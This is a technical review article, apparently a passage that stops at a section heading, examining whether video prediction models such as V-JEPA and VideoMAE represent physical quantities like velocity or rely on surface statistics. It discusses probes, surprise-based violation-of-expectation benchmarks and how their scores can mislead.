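# Do video prediction models represent physical quantities or surface statistics?

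## What it would mean for a video model to represent physics

A video prediction model is a neural network trained to fill in the missing parts of a video or to continue it. It learns from ordinary footage by making predictions, and a training program makes small adjustments to the network to reduce the difference between those predictions and the actual video. Nobody labels the footage with the speed of a car, the weight of a box or the position of a cat behind a sofa. Yet predicting well seems to require such information, and developers now offer many of these networks as *world models*, meaning learned models of how an environment changes, for use in prediction or planning. The networks may represent quantities like speed and weight internally, or they may rely on regularities of pixels and motion. Much of the difficulty in finding out is agreeing on what would count as an answer.

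Suppose a ball rolls across a video at 4 pixels per frame and passes behind a screen 80 pixels wide. A model that tracks position and velocity keeps both values after the ball disappears and adds the velocity to the position at every frame, so the ball reappears after 20 frames. At 5 pixels per frame, it reappears after 16. Replacing the ball with an orange or dimming the lights doesn't change the calculation. A model that matches familiar motion patterns has no such values. It blends the most similar clips from its training, which included many where something round went behind something flat and came out a little later. For an ordinary ball at an ordinary speed, the two models may produce the same video. Their predictions differ when the ball is faster than any in the training clips or the screen is much wider, because the pattern-matching model has no similar clips to blend, while the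 tracking model can still use the same calculation.

Here, a *physical quantity* is a variable of the scene itself, such as velocity. The streak of blur behind a fast ball is a *surface statistic*. It correlates with speed in most footage, but a short camera exposure removes it without changing the ball's speed. A surface statistic becomes a *shortcut* when it lets a model pass a test meant for the physical quantity.

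### Engines and heuristics

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) applies to neural networks a long-running debate in psychology about how people understand physics. On one side it places Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) and Ullman and others (2017), who liken intuitive physics to the physics engine of a video game. Such an engine stores a few state variables for each object, such as position, velocity and mass, and updates them step by step using general rules. It uses the same variables for every question, whether that is which way a tower will fall or where a ball will reappear. Other accounts, including Davis and others (2017), hold that people rely on perceptual shortcuts or on rules fitted to a particular kind of task, rather than on an engine. Davis and others wrote about containers. Someone who shuts marbles in a box can be sure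 they will still be in it after a bus ride, without knowing where each marble is or having enough detail to run a simulation.

These are two ends of a range. Joseph and colleagues cite reviews that treat them this way, including one that Battaglia and Tenenbaum themselves co-wrote. A single network can also combine the two. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a network trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Its internal activity encodes the state of the board, but it still relies on brittle rules of thumb to predict moves.

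### Four families of model

A network's prediction target partly determines what is useful for it to represent, and the models in this field use four different targets.

*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) introduces V-JEPA, which predicts descriptions of the hidden parts of a video rather than their pixels. The training program cuts a clip into blocks 16 pixels square and two frames deep, hides about nine tenths of them, and passes the rest to an *encoder*. The encoder turns each visible block into a list of numbers, its *features*, through a series of steps called *layers*. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a block has different features at each layer. A smaller network, the *predictor*, receives the encoder's output and the positions of the hidden blocks, and estimates the hidden blocks'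 features. The correct features come from a second copy of the encoder, which receives the whole clip and whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first copy's weights. This arrangement prevents the encoder from making prediction trivial by outputting the same numbers for every video.

The successor, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) argue in *V-JEPA 2* that such a target lets the network ignore unpredictable detail, such as the position of each blade of grass in a field, and focus on what is predictable, such as the trajectory of a moving object. This is a reason to expect the features to represent trajectories, but it doesn't show that they do.

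*VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) hides 90 to 95 per cent of a clip and trains a network to reconstruct the missing pixels. A patch hidden in one frame often looks almost the same in the next, so the network could fill the gap by copying instead of learning about motion. To make this harder, VideoMAE hides the same patches in every frame, a method called tube masking. On Something-Something V2, which tests whether a network can recognise actions by their motion, tube masking led to 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.3 for randomly scattered masks and 61.5 for hiding whole frames. The choice of what to hide therefore affects how much a network learns about motion from the same footage. *VideoMAE V2* (2023) extends the method to a network with a billion parameters.

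Diffusion generators learn to remove noise. A separate network first compresses the video into *latents*, a much smaller grid of numbers. In CogVideoX, by Yang, Teng and colleagues (2024), in *CogVideoX*, the compression is eightfold in height and width and fourfold in time. HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues (2025), in *LTX-Video*, go further: one of their tokens covers 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames, which is just long enough for the ball above to cross the width of a single block. The training program then mixes the latents with random noise, and the generator learns to undo the mixing. The recipe in *Wan* (2025) is

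x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀,

where x₁ is the clean video in compressed form, x₀ is pure noise and t runs from 0 to 1. From x_t the network has to predict the difference x₁ − x₀. The literature calls this difference the "velocity", an unlucky name here, since it is the direction from noise to video and has nothing to do with the speed of anything in the scene. To make a new video, the generator starts from noise and repeats the step many times. A newer model in the same line, *LTX-2* (2026), denoises picture and sound together.

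Next-token models treat video as a language model treats text. NVIDIA's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) includes one that turns a clip into a sequence of tokens, each a whole number from a vocabulary of 64,000, and predicts each token from all the earlier ones. The training loss is the sum of −log P(v_i | v_1, …, v_{i−1}), which is small when the network gave high probability to the tokens that followed. The same release contained a diffusion model, and NVIDIA has since moved its video generation toward diffusion. Ali, Fidler and colleagues (2025), in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, trained Cosmos-Predict2.5 with flow matching, which Wan also uses, and *Cosmos 3* (2026) uses next-token prediction only for language. A finding about "Cosmos" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was tested.

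An engineer cannot read an object's velocity directly from any of these families of models. Older world models, built for planning, kept an explicit state S and updated it at each step by a learned rule, S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t), where A is the action taken. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that most large video generators have no such variable and use the record of past frames instead. A single frame does not show how fast a ball is moving, or that a ball behind a screen still exists, so the network has to infer these things from the sequence, if it infers them at all. Text prompts make it harder to tell what a generator has learned. When it makes an apple fall, Wang and colleagues note, the cause may be something it has learned about falling or only a prompt that mentioned it.

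### Reading a quantity out of a network

Researchers usually look inside a video model with a *probe*, a small model trained to estimate a quantity from the larger model's frozen features. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results and a constant. Suppose an encoder gives every clip two features, a and b (real encoders give hundreds or thousands), and the probe has learned the rule speed = 3a − b + 1. For a clip with a = 2 and b = 2, the probe estimates a speed of 5 pixels per frame.

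Researchers score the probe on clips it did not train on. If four such clips have true speeds of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the probe predicts 3, 4, 5 and 8, its squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average speed, 5, for every clip would give squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, or 20 in all. The score R² is one minus the ratio of these sums, here 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A perfect readout scores 1, the average guess scores 0, and a readout worse than that scores below zero. A quantity that a probe can read well is *decodable*. Probes work on the predictor's features as well as the encoder's, so researchers can use them to look for traces of an object that has gone out of sight.

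The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the speed by itself from almost any input, so its success would not be evidence about the encoder. But even a simple probe can succeed without an encoder. Suppose a video is a single row of ten pixels, and a ball lights pixel 3 in the first frame and pixel 7 in the last. Multiplying each pixel's brightness by its position in the row, adding up each frame, and subtracting the first total from the last gives 7 − 3 = 4, the distance the ball travelled. This calculation is a weighted sum of raw pixels, which is a linear probe. It works because the camera is fixed, so the ball's displacement is the same as its change in pixel position. If the camera instead turns so that the whole picture shifts two pixels to the right between the frames, the ball lands on pixel 9 and the same sum gives 6, although the ball still travelled 4.

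Mehta and Baviskar (2026) ran into this problem in *CALIPER*. With a fixed camera, raw pixels and even an untrained network supported predictions of how far an object would slide about as well as V-JEPA 2 did. The three differed more in performance once the camera, lighting and clutter varied.

Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple readout can get the quantity from the raw input. This condition is harder to meet than it looks. A theorem by Floris Takens implies that, under mild conditions, a series of measurements of one variable is enough to reconstruct the whole system behind it. For a system of n dimensions, 2n + 1 successive measurements are enough. Video supplies long series of measurements, so a layer that mirrors the full dynamics of a pendulum may only have repackaged what was in the frames. One check Li and colleagues suggest is to fit the same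 probe to a network with random weights and see whether it does worse.

### Four claims

The statement that a model represents velocity can mean at least four things, and it is easy to prove one and announce another.

The weakest claim is that velocity is *decodable*. A high R² on new clips supports this claim, provided that the cameras vary and the same probe does clearly worse on raw pixels and on an untrained network. A low R² counts against it, as does a pixel baseline that matches the encoder. The low R² is the less decisive of the two, since velocity may be present in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

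A stronger claim is that the model represents the quantity in a *compact and reusable* form, as in the engine account. Joseph and colleagues derive predictions from this account about a network's internals. The network should represent motion as horizontal and vertical components, and derive acceleration from velocity represented at an earlier stage. Each variable should occupy few dimensions of the feature space, each object's motion should be represented in particular patches, and different tasks should use the same variables. Variables spread over dozens of dimensions, or represented separately for each task, would be evidence against the account. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests reuse through a model's behaviour, by observing how it adapts to new tasks whose answers depend only on the supposed state. If velocity is a stored variable, the model should learn from a few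 examples to predict which of two balls reaches the wall first, regardless of their colour.

How much compactness should count is debatable. Joseph and colleagues treat the lack of a compact representation as support for the heuristic view. But they also note that primate visual cortex encodes the direction of motion across a population of neurons, and the engine theorists were describing brains. A representation can encode velocity without being compact. Separate representations for separate tasks seem to be stronger evidence against an engine, because an engine is meant to be reused across tasks.

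A quantity is *used* when changing its internal trace changes the model's predictions as it should. Being able to decode the quantity doesn't establish this. Li and colleagues imagine features that fall into two parts, one containing the world model and the other supplying everything that later layers read. A probe would find the quantity, but the quantity would have no effect on the output. Testing for use therefore requires an intervention. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character of product reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. When researchers fixed that neuron at one value, the network wrote praise, and at another it wrote complaints. For the rolling ball, this kind of test, called *steering*, would shift the features from "4 pixels per frame" to "5" and check whether the predicted ball emerges after 16 frames instead of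 20. The complementary test, *erasure*, removes the directions from which a probe can read the speed. If the prediction stays just as good, that is some evidence against use, but it isn't conclusive, because a network may hold the same information in several places and lose one copy without harm.

The last claim is that the dependence *holds in new conditions*, outside the range or the combinations that the training videos covered. Suppose no training ball moved faster than 8 pixels per frame, and the test ball moves at 10. A model that uses the ball's actual speed predicts that it will emerge from behind the screen after 8 frames. A model that treats the ball as moving at the fastest speed seen in training predicts 10 frames. Li and colleagues call the intermediate outcome a *local* world model, which works for some states of the world and not for others, and they suspect that general-purpose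 systems will achieve nothing better.

Correct predictions alone do not show what a model represents internally. A program could give the next position in tic-tac-toe without error from a lookup table, as Li and colleagues point out, and it would be odd to say that it had a model of the game. Video has too many possible cases for such a table. A model that gets the exit time right for speeds that no training clip contained must be doing more than looking up stored cases, but we can't tell from the exit time alone whether it tracks a velocity or follows some rule that happens to work at those speeds too.

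## Surprise tests with possible and impossible videos

Researchers can test what a video prediction model has learned about physics by showing it an impossible event and measuring its prediction error. The method, *violation of expectation*, comes from research on infants. A baby watches two scenes that are identical except that one breaks a physical rule. For example, a toy goes behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. If babies look longer at that scene, psychologists infer that they expected the toy to be there. Babies may also look longer at whatever is brighter or busier, so experimenters usually show ordinary scenes first, until the novelty has worn off.

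A video model has no gaze to measure, but it does have a prediction error. A test program gives the model the first few frames of a short window, called the context, and the predictor estimates the features of the frames that follow. The program then encodes the frames that really followed and computes

S_t = ‖predicted features − actual features‖₁,

which means taking the difference for each feature, dropping the minus signs and adding up. This is the model's *surprise* for the window that starts at frame t. The program slides the window along both clips, averages the surprise over each, and picks the clip with the higher average as the impossible one. Guessing gets half the pairs right.

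Suppose each clip yields four windows, and a screen lifts during the third. If the ball is still there, the errors are 0.50, 0.54, 0.52 and 0.52, an average of 0.52. If the ball has vanished, they are 0.50, 0.54, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.56. The model gets the pair right because the impossible clip has the higher average, and even a gap of 0.001 would have been enough. Now suppose the same event happens outdoors, in front of a windy hedge whose unpredictable leaves raise every error by 0.10. The possible clip now averages 0.62, more than the 0.56 for the impossible clip indoors. Comparing the two clips in a pair still works, but no single cut-off separates possible from impossible clips in both settings.

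### V-JEPA on three benchmarks

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) ran this test on V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, using three benchmarks that were not part of its training. IntPhys pairs simulated clips that match pixel for pixel except for the violation. GRASP is also simulated and covers more properties in less varied scenes. InfLevel-lab uses real footage. V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab.

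If the clips in a pair differ in some accidental way, 50 per cent is the wrong baseline, so Garrido and colleagues also tested 20 copies of the network with random weights. V-JEPA was the only model to beat these untrained networks significantly on all three benchmarks. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly above them, as did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models from 2024 that accept video. The language models received both clips and a written question asking which was impossible.

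For a breakdown by property, the researchers trained five smaller V-JEPA models on instructional videos. These are the properties on which the five did significantly better than the untrained networks, with average accuracy in per cent:

| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Permanence (objects don't vanish or appear) | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Continuity (objects don't jump between places) | 86.3 | 51.2 |
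| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Support (objects on a platform stay, others fall) | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Inertia (objects don't change course by themselves) | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel-lab | Permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain on GRASP for colour constancy, solidity (objects don't pass through each other) or collision (an object that gets hit should move). It also showed none on InfLevel-lab for gravity or solidity, but those two results mean little. Judging those clips requires remembering an earlier video that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time.

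The failures on solidity and collision matter more. V-JEPA did well when the violation involved one object and poorly when it involved two. This pattern would be unexpected in a physics engine that stored each object's position and size, since it would need little else to rule out two objects in the same place. Garrido and colleagues suggest more ordinary causes: the frame rate was too low to capture contact, and the training footage contained too few collisions.

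They also varied the training data, model size and masking. With only 128 hours of distinct video, repeated to keep computation the same, accuracy on IntPhys stayed above 70 per cent for every property. A model with 115 million parameters scored over 85 per cent. The choice of footage made a larger difference. Models trained only on Something-Something V2, a collection of short clips of hand movements, scored near chance, while instructional videos gave the best results. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered accuracy by about 5 points on IntPhys and about 20 on recognising actions. Hiding the end of each clip, which resembles the test more closely, gave slightly worse results than ordinary block masking.

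Garrido and colleagues conclude from this that predicting in a learned feature space is enough to acquire intuitive physics, and that a network doesn't need the inborn "core knowledge" that some psychologists attribute to infants. The second conclusion follows if the test does measure intuitive physics.

### Checking the scores

The number of context frames affects the score. For GRASP and InfLevel-lab, the researchers chose the number that gave the highest accuracy for each property, and they describe the result as the best performance attainable. Choosing this way raises any model's score, even if the model is guessing, but this matters less because the untrained networks had the same advantage. When the researchers fixed the context at two frames everywhere, V-JEPA's scores fell but stayed above chance. On IntPhys, they avoided the choice by taking the lowest surprise over all context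 lengths.

Some of the benchmarks also contain clues unrelated to physics. GRASP's designers meant its clips to be judged one at a time, and Garrido and colleagues found that untrained networks could exploit accidental differences between them. InfLevel-lab is a clearer case. To remove the need for the earlier video, the researchers relabelled the gravity and solidity clips as if every container were intact. Scores rose sharply, but untrained networks' scores rose too. In the clips now labelled "possible", an object drops into a cup and nothing more happens. In the "impossible" clips, it falls through and bounces on the table, and a bouncing object is harder to predict whether or not the event is physically possible.

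The IntPhys result is harder to explain away. Its scenes come in sets of four, arranged so that an outcome that is possible in one pair is impossible in the other. A model whose error is always higher when the screen lifts to show an empty floor would be right on the pair in which a ball went behind the screen and wrong on the pair in which nothing did, so it would score 50 per cent. Consistently higher error on one kind of ending therefore can't produce a score of 98 per cent. The result also held up on the benchmark's private test set, which has 3,600 clips per property. The largest V-JEPA was wrong on fewer than 0.3 per cent of pairs there. It remains doubtful how far success in tidy simulated scenes carries over to anything else.

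### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) keeps the four-clip design but uses harder scenes. Its 1,416 photorealistic clips have shadows, textured backgrounds and, in many cases, a moving camera. Something hides the object in every scene, often for longer than in the earlier benchmarks. V-JEPA fell from 98.3 per cent on IntPhys to 53.8 on the main part of IntPhys 2, and V-JEPA 2 fell from 87.2 to 57.5. Cosmos-Predict1-4B, an NVIDIA model that predicts the future in a code designed for reconstructing pictures, fell from 85.4 to 49.4. Its IntPhys score counts against the idea that only models using learned features can do well on that test. On IntPhys 2, GPT-4o scored 53.8 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 55.6 and people 96.4. People and the language models judged clips one at a time, which is harder than choosing between the two clips of a pair, as the prediction models did.

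Even the models' small margins over 50 per cent probably overstate their accuracy, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. If a model guessed on all 506 pairs in twelve independent runs, its best run would average about 53.6 per cent, almost exactly what V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 scored. V-JEPA 2's 57.5 per cent is too high to explain this way. On the held-out clips, which each model was tested on only once, V-JEPA 2 got 97 of 172 pairs right. A model that guessed would do at least that well about one time in eighteen.

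More recent results are not much different. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports scores of roughly 55 to 68 per cent for probes trained on the benchmark's own labels, although these probes do not measure surprise. Some changes to training also raise IntPhys scores without a matching gain in object permanence.

Bordes and colleagues attribute the collapse in scores to memory, because the models take in few frames at a time and the objects stay hidden for longer. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) consider the training footage instead in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, an opinion paper with an experiment. Infants learn about objects from far less visual input than these models receive, perhaps because what they see is more useful. The researchers trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of head-camera video from three young children, and tested it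 on IntPhys 2. It scored 50 per cent. In the same evaluation, V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52 per cent, a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of instructional video scored 54, and a pixel-predicting model trained on SAYCam scored 53.

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and that models may also need information about an agent's own actions and movements. Their experiment only weakly supports this. Every model scored near the bottom of the scale, so we can't tell from the scores which kind of footage is better, and a shortage of memory would produce the same result. SAYCam is also a small sample of what a child sees. The low scores may also have another cause. In the plots of surprise over time, the curves for the possible and impossible clips of a pair were nearly the same, so tiny fluctuations could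 decide which clip had the higher average.

### Surprise without a predictor

A diffusion generator has no separate predictor whose output one could compare with the next frames. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, use its training task instead. They add the same random noise to a valid and an invalid clip, let the generator estimate the noise, and average the squared error over several noise levels. A generator that has learned how real videos look should have a lower error on the valid clip. Their score is the share of comparisons in which it doesn't:

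error rate = (number of pairs with loss(valid) ≥ loss(invalid)) / (number of pairs).

A scene with three valid and four invalid versions gives twelve pairs, and getting six wrong is an error rate of 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The method assumes that a lower loss means a more probable video. But the loss only limits how improbable the video can be under the model, and that limit may be tighter for one clip than for another.

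Yuan and colleagues tested 12 generators on 12 simulated scenarios, including colliding balls, waving cloth, falling droplets and moving shadows. Average error rates ranged from 43.6 per cent for Hunyuan T2V to 60.8 per cent for AnimateDiff. The rankings agreed well with people's judgements of the physics in generated videos. Newer and larger models tended to do better. For example, Wan's 14-billion-parameter version had an average error rate of 43.8 per cent, compared with 48.0 per cent for its 1.3-billion-parameter version.

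The results behind these averages vary widely by scenario. The larger Wan model was wrong in only 13.3 per cent of pendulum comparisons but in 64 per cent of those with a flowing river. Another generator, Mochi, was wrong in 84.4 per cent of comparisons in which something hits a pyramid of blocks. A model that represented nothing about collisions would be wrong about half the time, so Mochi must be responding consistently to something, perhaps the amount of motion, that makes the valid clips harder to denoise. Some of the good scores may have a similar cause.

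Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, provide a reason to think so. They use image encoders trained only on still pictures. An encoder maps each frame of a clip to a point in its feature space, and the clip becomes a path through these points. They compute five measures of the path's irregularity: the average angle of its turns, how much the angles vary, how much the step length varies, how abruptly the steps change, and how badly a linear rule predicts the next point from the previous ones. They pick the clip with the more irregular path as the impossible one.

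A single measure of jerkiness, computed with a single encoder, gets 78 to 81 per cent of the LikePhys pairs right, while the best diffusion generator gets 56. Internò and colleagues say they do not claim that their encoders represent physics. The score also doesn't depend on the direction of time, so a film of a river gets the same value when it runs backwards, although reversed flow is one of the violations in LikePhys. A video model could therefore also get most pairs right by registering jerkiness.

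On IntPhys 2, single encoders reach 59 to 62 per cent accuracy. Internò and colleagues also report 93.3 per cent for a combination of four encoders, which is close to human accuracy, but this result should not yet count as a solution. Their rule follows whichever encoder has the most extreme score. If each encoder is right about 60 per cent of the time, the rule can reach 93.3 per cent only if the one with the most extreme score is nearly always right when they disagree. For comparison, at least one of four coin-toss guesses would be correct 93.75 per cent of the time. The paper also reports inconsistent figures for one encoder, with 61.7 per cent overall but only 50 to 53 per cent on each of the three difficulty levels that make up the whole.

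### What the error responds to

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, built a test in which the same motion is physically possible in some scenes and impossible in others. In their simulated scenes, a ball drops toward either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is possible only with the platform, and falling further is possible only with the opening. Across 256 versions of the scene, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping than for falling, whether the ball was above the platform or the opening. An experiment with only the opening would therefore have looked like a success, while one with only the platform would have suggested that the model had physics backwards. A fixed error cut-off, set on separate scenes, classified 53.9 per cent of clips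 correctly and flagged about 69 per cent of the possible ones as impossible.

The error also changed when the physics did not. Hristov and colleagues took clips from another benchmark, Physion++, and repeated a single frame for the whole window. This left no motion to predict, yet V-JEPA 2's error rose on average. The error fell when they shifted the colours of an entire clip. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a small model trained with actions has higher surprise when an object teleports, as expected, but Hristov and colleagues found that the same model's error also rises when only an object's colour is different.

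Averaging the error over the whole picture also complicates these tests, since the violation may occupy only a few patches. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation becomes visible and measured the error only there. They used Physical Concepts, an older set of simulated pairs. On its continuity pairs, the accuracy of the SAYCam model of Su and colleagues dropped from about 80 per cent with the usual average to 54 with the local measure, so most of its success came from parts of the video where nothing impossible was happening. A larger V-JEPA model trained on internet video went from 68 to 73, which suggests that its errors did occur where the violations were visible. For a model that Xu and Cai trained on head-camera footage, the two measures disagreed on 28.7 per cent of pairs early in training but on only about 11 per cent by the end,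 when accuracy was still near chance.

Comparing clips in pairs makes the test easier because the effect is small. When an object vanished in IntPhys, V-JEPA's average error rose by about 0.008 from roughly 0.56, less than the ordinary variation between scenes. Subtracting one paired clip's error from the other's removes that variation and leaves the 0.008. On the private test set, the smaller V-JEPA chose wrongly in 1.4 per cent of permanence pairs. When Garrido and colleagues instead compared the peak surprise of possible and impossible clips from different scenes, it ranked them wrongly 40 per cent of the time. The largest V-JEPA did so 19 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people.

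A high score on sets of four clips is still evidence about what a model represents internally, and in one respect it is better evidence than a probe, because the test uses the model's own prediction rather than a readout that a researcher trained afterwards. To score well, the model must produce a large error for an empty floor after a ball has rolled behind the screen, and a small error for the same floor when nothing has. The features that the test compares must therefore contain a trace of the ball. That trace need not be in the prediction. V-JEPA's target encoder receives the whole window, including the context, so the "actual" features of the empty floor may also differ depending on what came before.

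The trace also doesn't have to resemble a position or a velocity. The violations in IntPhys are all-or-nothing, in that the ball is either present or missing. Both models of the rolling ball, the one that adds a velocity at every frame and the one that blends familiar clips, would have a higher error if no ball came out from behind the screen. To test for velocity, an experimenter would have to let the ball reappear at many moments and find the one with the lowest error. If the model tracks velocity, that moment should come earlier for a faster ball, and by the right number of frames. A model that passed at many speeds would have to carry something that varies with speed, but the experimenter couldn't tell from the error whether that is one stored value or a separate rule for each kind of scene.

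## Probing video encoders for plausibility, speed and direction

A probe can test whether speed and direction are readable from an encoder's features, without using the prediction error. Joseph and colleagues trained probes on every layer of VideoMAE-v2 and of V-JEPA 2 in its Large, Huge and Giant sizes. They froze each encoder and averaged the features of all the blocks in a clip, which gave one list of numbers per layer (1,024 in V-JEPA 2 Large). They trained a separate linear probe on each layer's list, and a stronger type of probe on the features before averaging. The depth at which a quantity becomes readable gives some idea of how much processing the network needs to produce it.

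### The Physics Emergence Zone

The first task was to classify IntPhys clips as possible or impossible. Linear probes on the early layers of V-JEPA 2 were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. About a third of the way through the encoder, their accuracy rose abruptly to between 85 and 95 per cent. It peaked in the middle third and then fell toward the output. Joseph and colleagues call the depth of the jump the *Physics Emergence Zone*. It lies at about the same relative depth in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, whether the violation is a vanishing object, a change of shape or a broken path. The largest VideoMAE-v2 has a similar jump, but the smaller versions don't show it reliably. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reproduces the mid-depth rise in V-JEPA 2.

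A small version of the original VideoMAE shows no jump. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) reports probe accuracy on IntPhys of 69.8 per cent after the first of the model's 12 layers and a maximum of 70.1 per cent after the sixth. Both figures may be too high. IntPhys has only 360 labelled clips, and Alam reversed a probe's answers when it scored below 50 per cent on held-out clips, so even a probe that guessed at random would average above 50 per cent.

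To test whether the jump at one third of the depth was specific to physics, Joseph and colleagues trained the same probes to count objects in CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding objects, to classify photographs from ImageNet, and to recognise actions in Something-Something V2. None of these tasks produced the jump, but telling ordinary clips from clips with shuffled frames did. The zone where the jump occurs therefore seems to be where the features begin to reflect the order of events across a whole clip, which is narrower than the zone's name suggests. A cube that turns into a cone and a clip with its frames out of order both break the continuity of the video, and a network could detect either without representing velocity.

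The fall toward the output may come from the training task, since the last layers have to serve the prediction target and may drop detail about individual objects. Joseph and colleagues checked whether the middle layers are more useful by training a new V-JEPA 2 predictor on each layer's features and running the surprise test. The middle layers gave the best results, but the new predictor also did well on the features of the first layer, where the linear probes had found almost nothing. The information needed to detect the violations was therefore present from the start, and a network with several layers could extract it. At the zone, the information becomes easier for a simple readout to extract.

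### Speed, direction and acceleration

To look for quantities and not just a yes-or-no label, Joseph and colleagues rendered clips of a single ball on a plain, frictionless floor, filmed by a fixed camera directly overhead. Each clip has 16 frames and lasts two thirds of a second. In 392 clips, the ball moves at constant velocity from one of seven starting positions, in one of eight directions and at one of seven speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second. In another 280 clips, it starts at rest and a constant force accelerates it at 2 to 10 metres per second squared.

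A velocity can be described in Cartesian form, by its horizontal and vertical components, or in polar form, by its speed and direction. A ball that moves 3 pixels right and 4 pixels up per frame has the Cartesian velocity (3, 4). Its speed is √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels per frame, and its direction is about 53 degrees. The two forms contain the same information, but a linear probe can't convert one into the other because the conversion is nonlinear. The form that a linear probe can read is therefore a clue to how the network encodes motion. For direction, the probe estimates the sine and cosine of the angle, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree have similar values.

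Speed and the magnitude of acceleration were readable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only at the zone. The Cartesian components of velocity also became more readable there, because each is the speed multiplied by the sine or cosine of the direction. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the polar form, speed and direction, dominates, although they had expected a physics engine to store the Cartesian components.

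Speed can be read out from early layers, but this is weak evidence that those layers represent motion. Even the fastest ball moves only 0.29 metres between frames, less than half its diameter of 0.6 metres, so the area of the picture that changes between frames grows almost in proportion to speed. A network can therefore measure speed in these clips from the number of pixels that change, whatever the ball's direction. That surface statistic would no longer track speed if the camera moved or the balls differed in size.

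Direction is different because it requires comparing positions over time. The sum described earlier, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by its position, would recover the ball's displacement from these clips without any network. But it requires each pixel's position, and averaging over blocks discards most of that information. At the zone, direction appears in a form that survives the averaging. Two tests on V-JEPA 2 Large support this interpretation. Probes that received only a single block's features could read direction from layer 8 but not from layer 7. When Joseph and colleagues trained a probe on one half of the picture and tested it on the other, it began to work at about the same depth. A rule fitted to particular pixel positions would not transfer between halves. From the zone onward, leftward motion has a similar effect on the features wherever in the picture it occurs, which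 is the best evidence in these experiments for a representation of motion itself.

This representation may still not capture each object's motion separately. After the zone, many blocks carry the ball's direction, which Joseph and colleagues take as evidence against an engine that stores each object's motion separately. But the scene contains only one ball, so the remaining blocks have no other motion to encode. CLEVRER is a better test because its scenes contain several objects. The readout of each object's velocity improved at the same depth on CLEVRER, but its R² reached only about 0.2 on average.

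Joseph and colleagues' test of acceleration can't distinguish it from average speed. They found acceleration readable at the same depth as velocity and concluded that the network doesn't derive acceleration from velocity, as a physics engine would. But every accelerating ball started from rest, so its average speed over the first two thirds of a second, in metres per second, was always a third of its acceleration. For example, a ball that accelerates at 6 metres per second squared averages 2 metres per second. A probe could therefore get every acceleration right by reading the average speed and multiplying it by three. Telling the two quantities apart would require balls that start at different speeds.

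### The ring of direction-tuned units

Joseph and colleagues also examined single units of V-JEPA 2. For each unit they fitted the formula

activity = b₀ + b₁·cos θ + b₂·sin θ,

where θ is the ball's direction. A unit with b₁ = b₂ = 0.5 is most active when the ball moves at 45 degrees and least active when it moves the opposite way, at 225 degrees. At layer 8 most units fitted the formula well, and their preferred directions covered the whole circle. Plotted by their tuning, the units form a ring. At layer 0 the tuning was sporadic and disorganised. The ring resembles the population code for direction in primate visual cortex. Speed has no such ring, but a ring would be odd for a quantity that doesn't return to its starting value as an angle does. The clips contain only eight directions, 45 degrees apart, so the smooth tuning curves between them come from the formula and not from measurements.

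The network uses many dimensions to represent direction, although the ring alone would fit in two. To count them, Joseph and colleagues trained a direction probe, removed the axes it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. Direction took up about 40 to 50 dimensions at the zone and up to 80 near the output. With a stricter stopping rule, the count was between 62 and 136 in most of the middle layers. Changing the direction that a probe reads also requires intervening on many of these axes at once.

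This is evidence against a compact state variable, meaning a few numbers stored in one place. But each successive probe could still read direction after the experimenters had removed the axes of all the previous ones, so the features encode direction many times over. Forty dimensions could hold twenty copies of one two-number code. An engineer might build that much duplication into a physics engine to make it robust.

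### Does the network reuse direction to judge plausibility?

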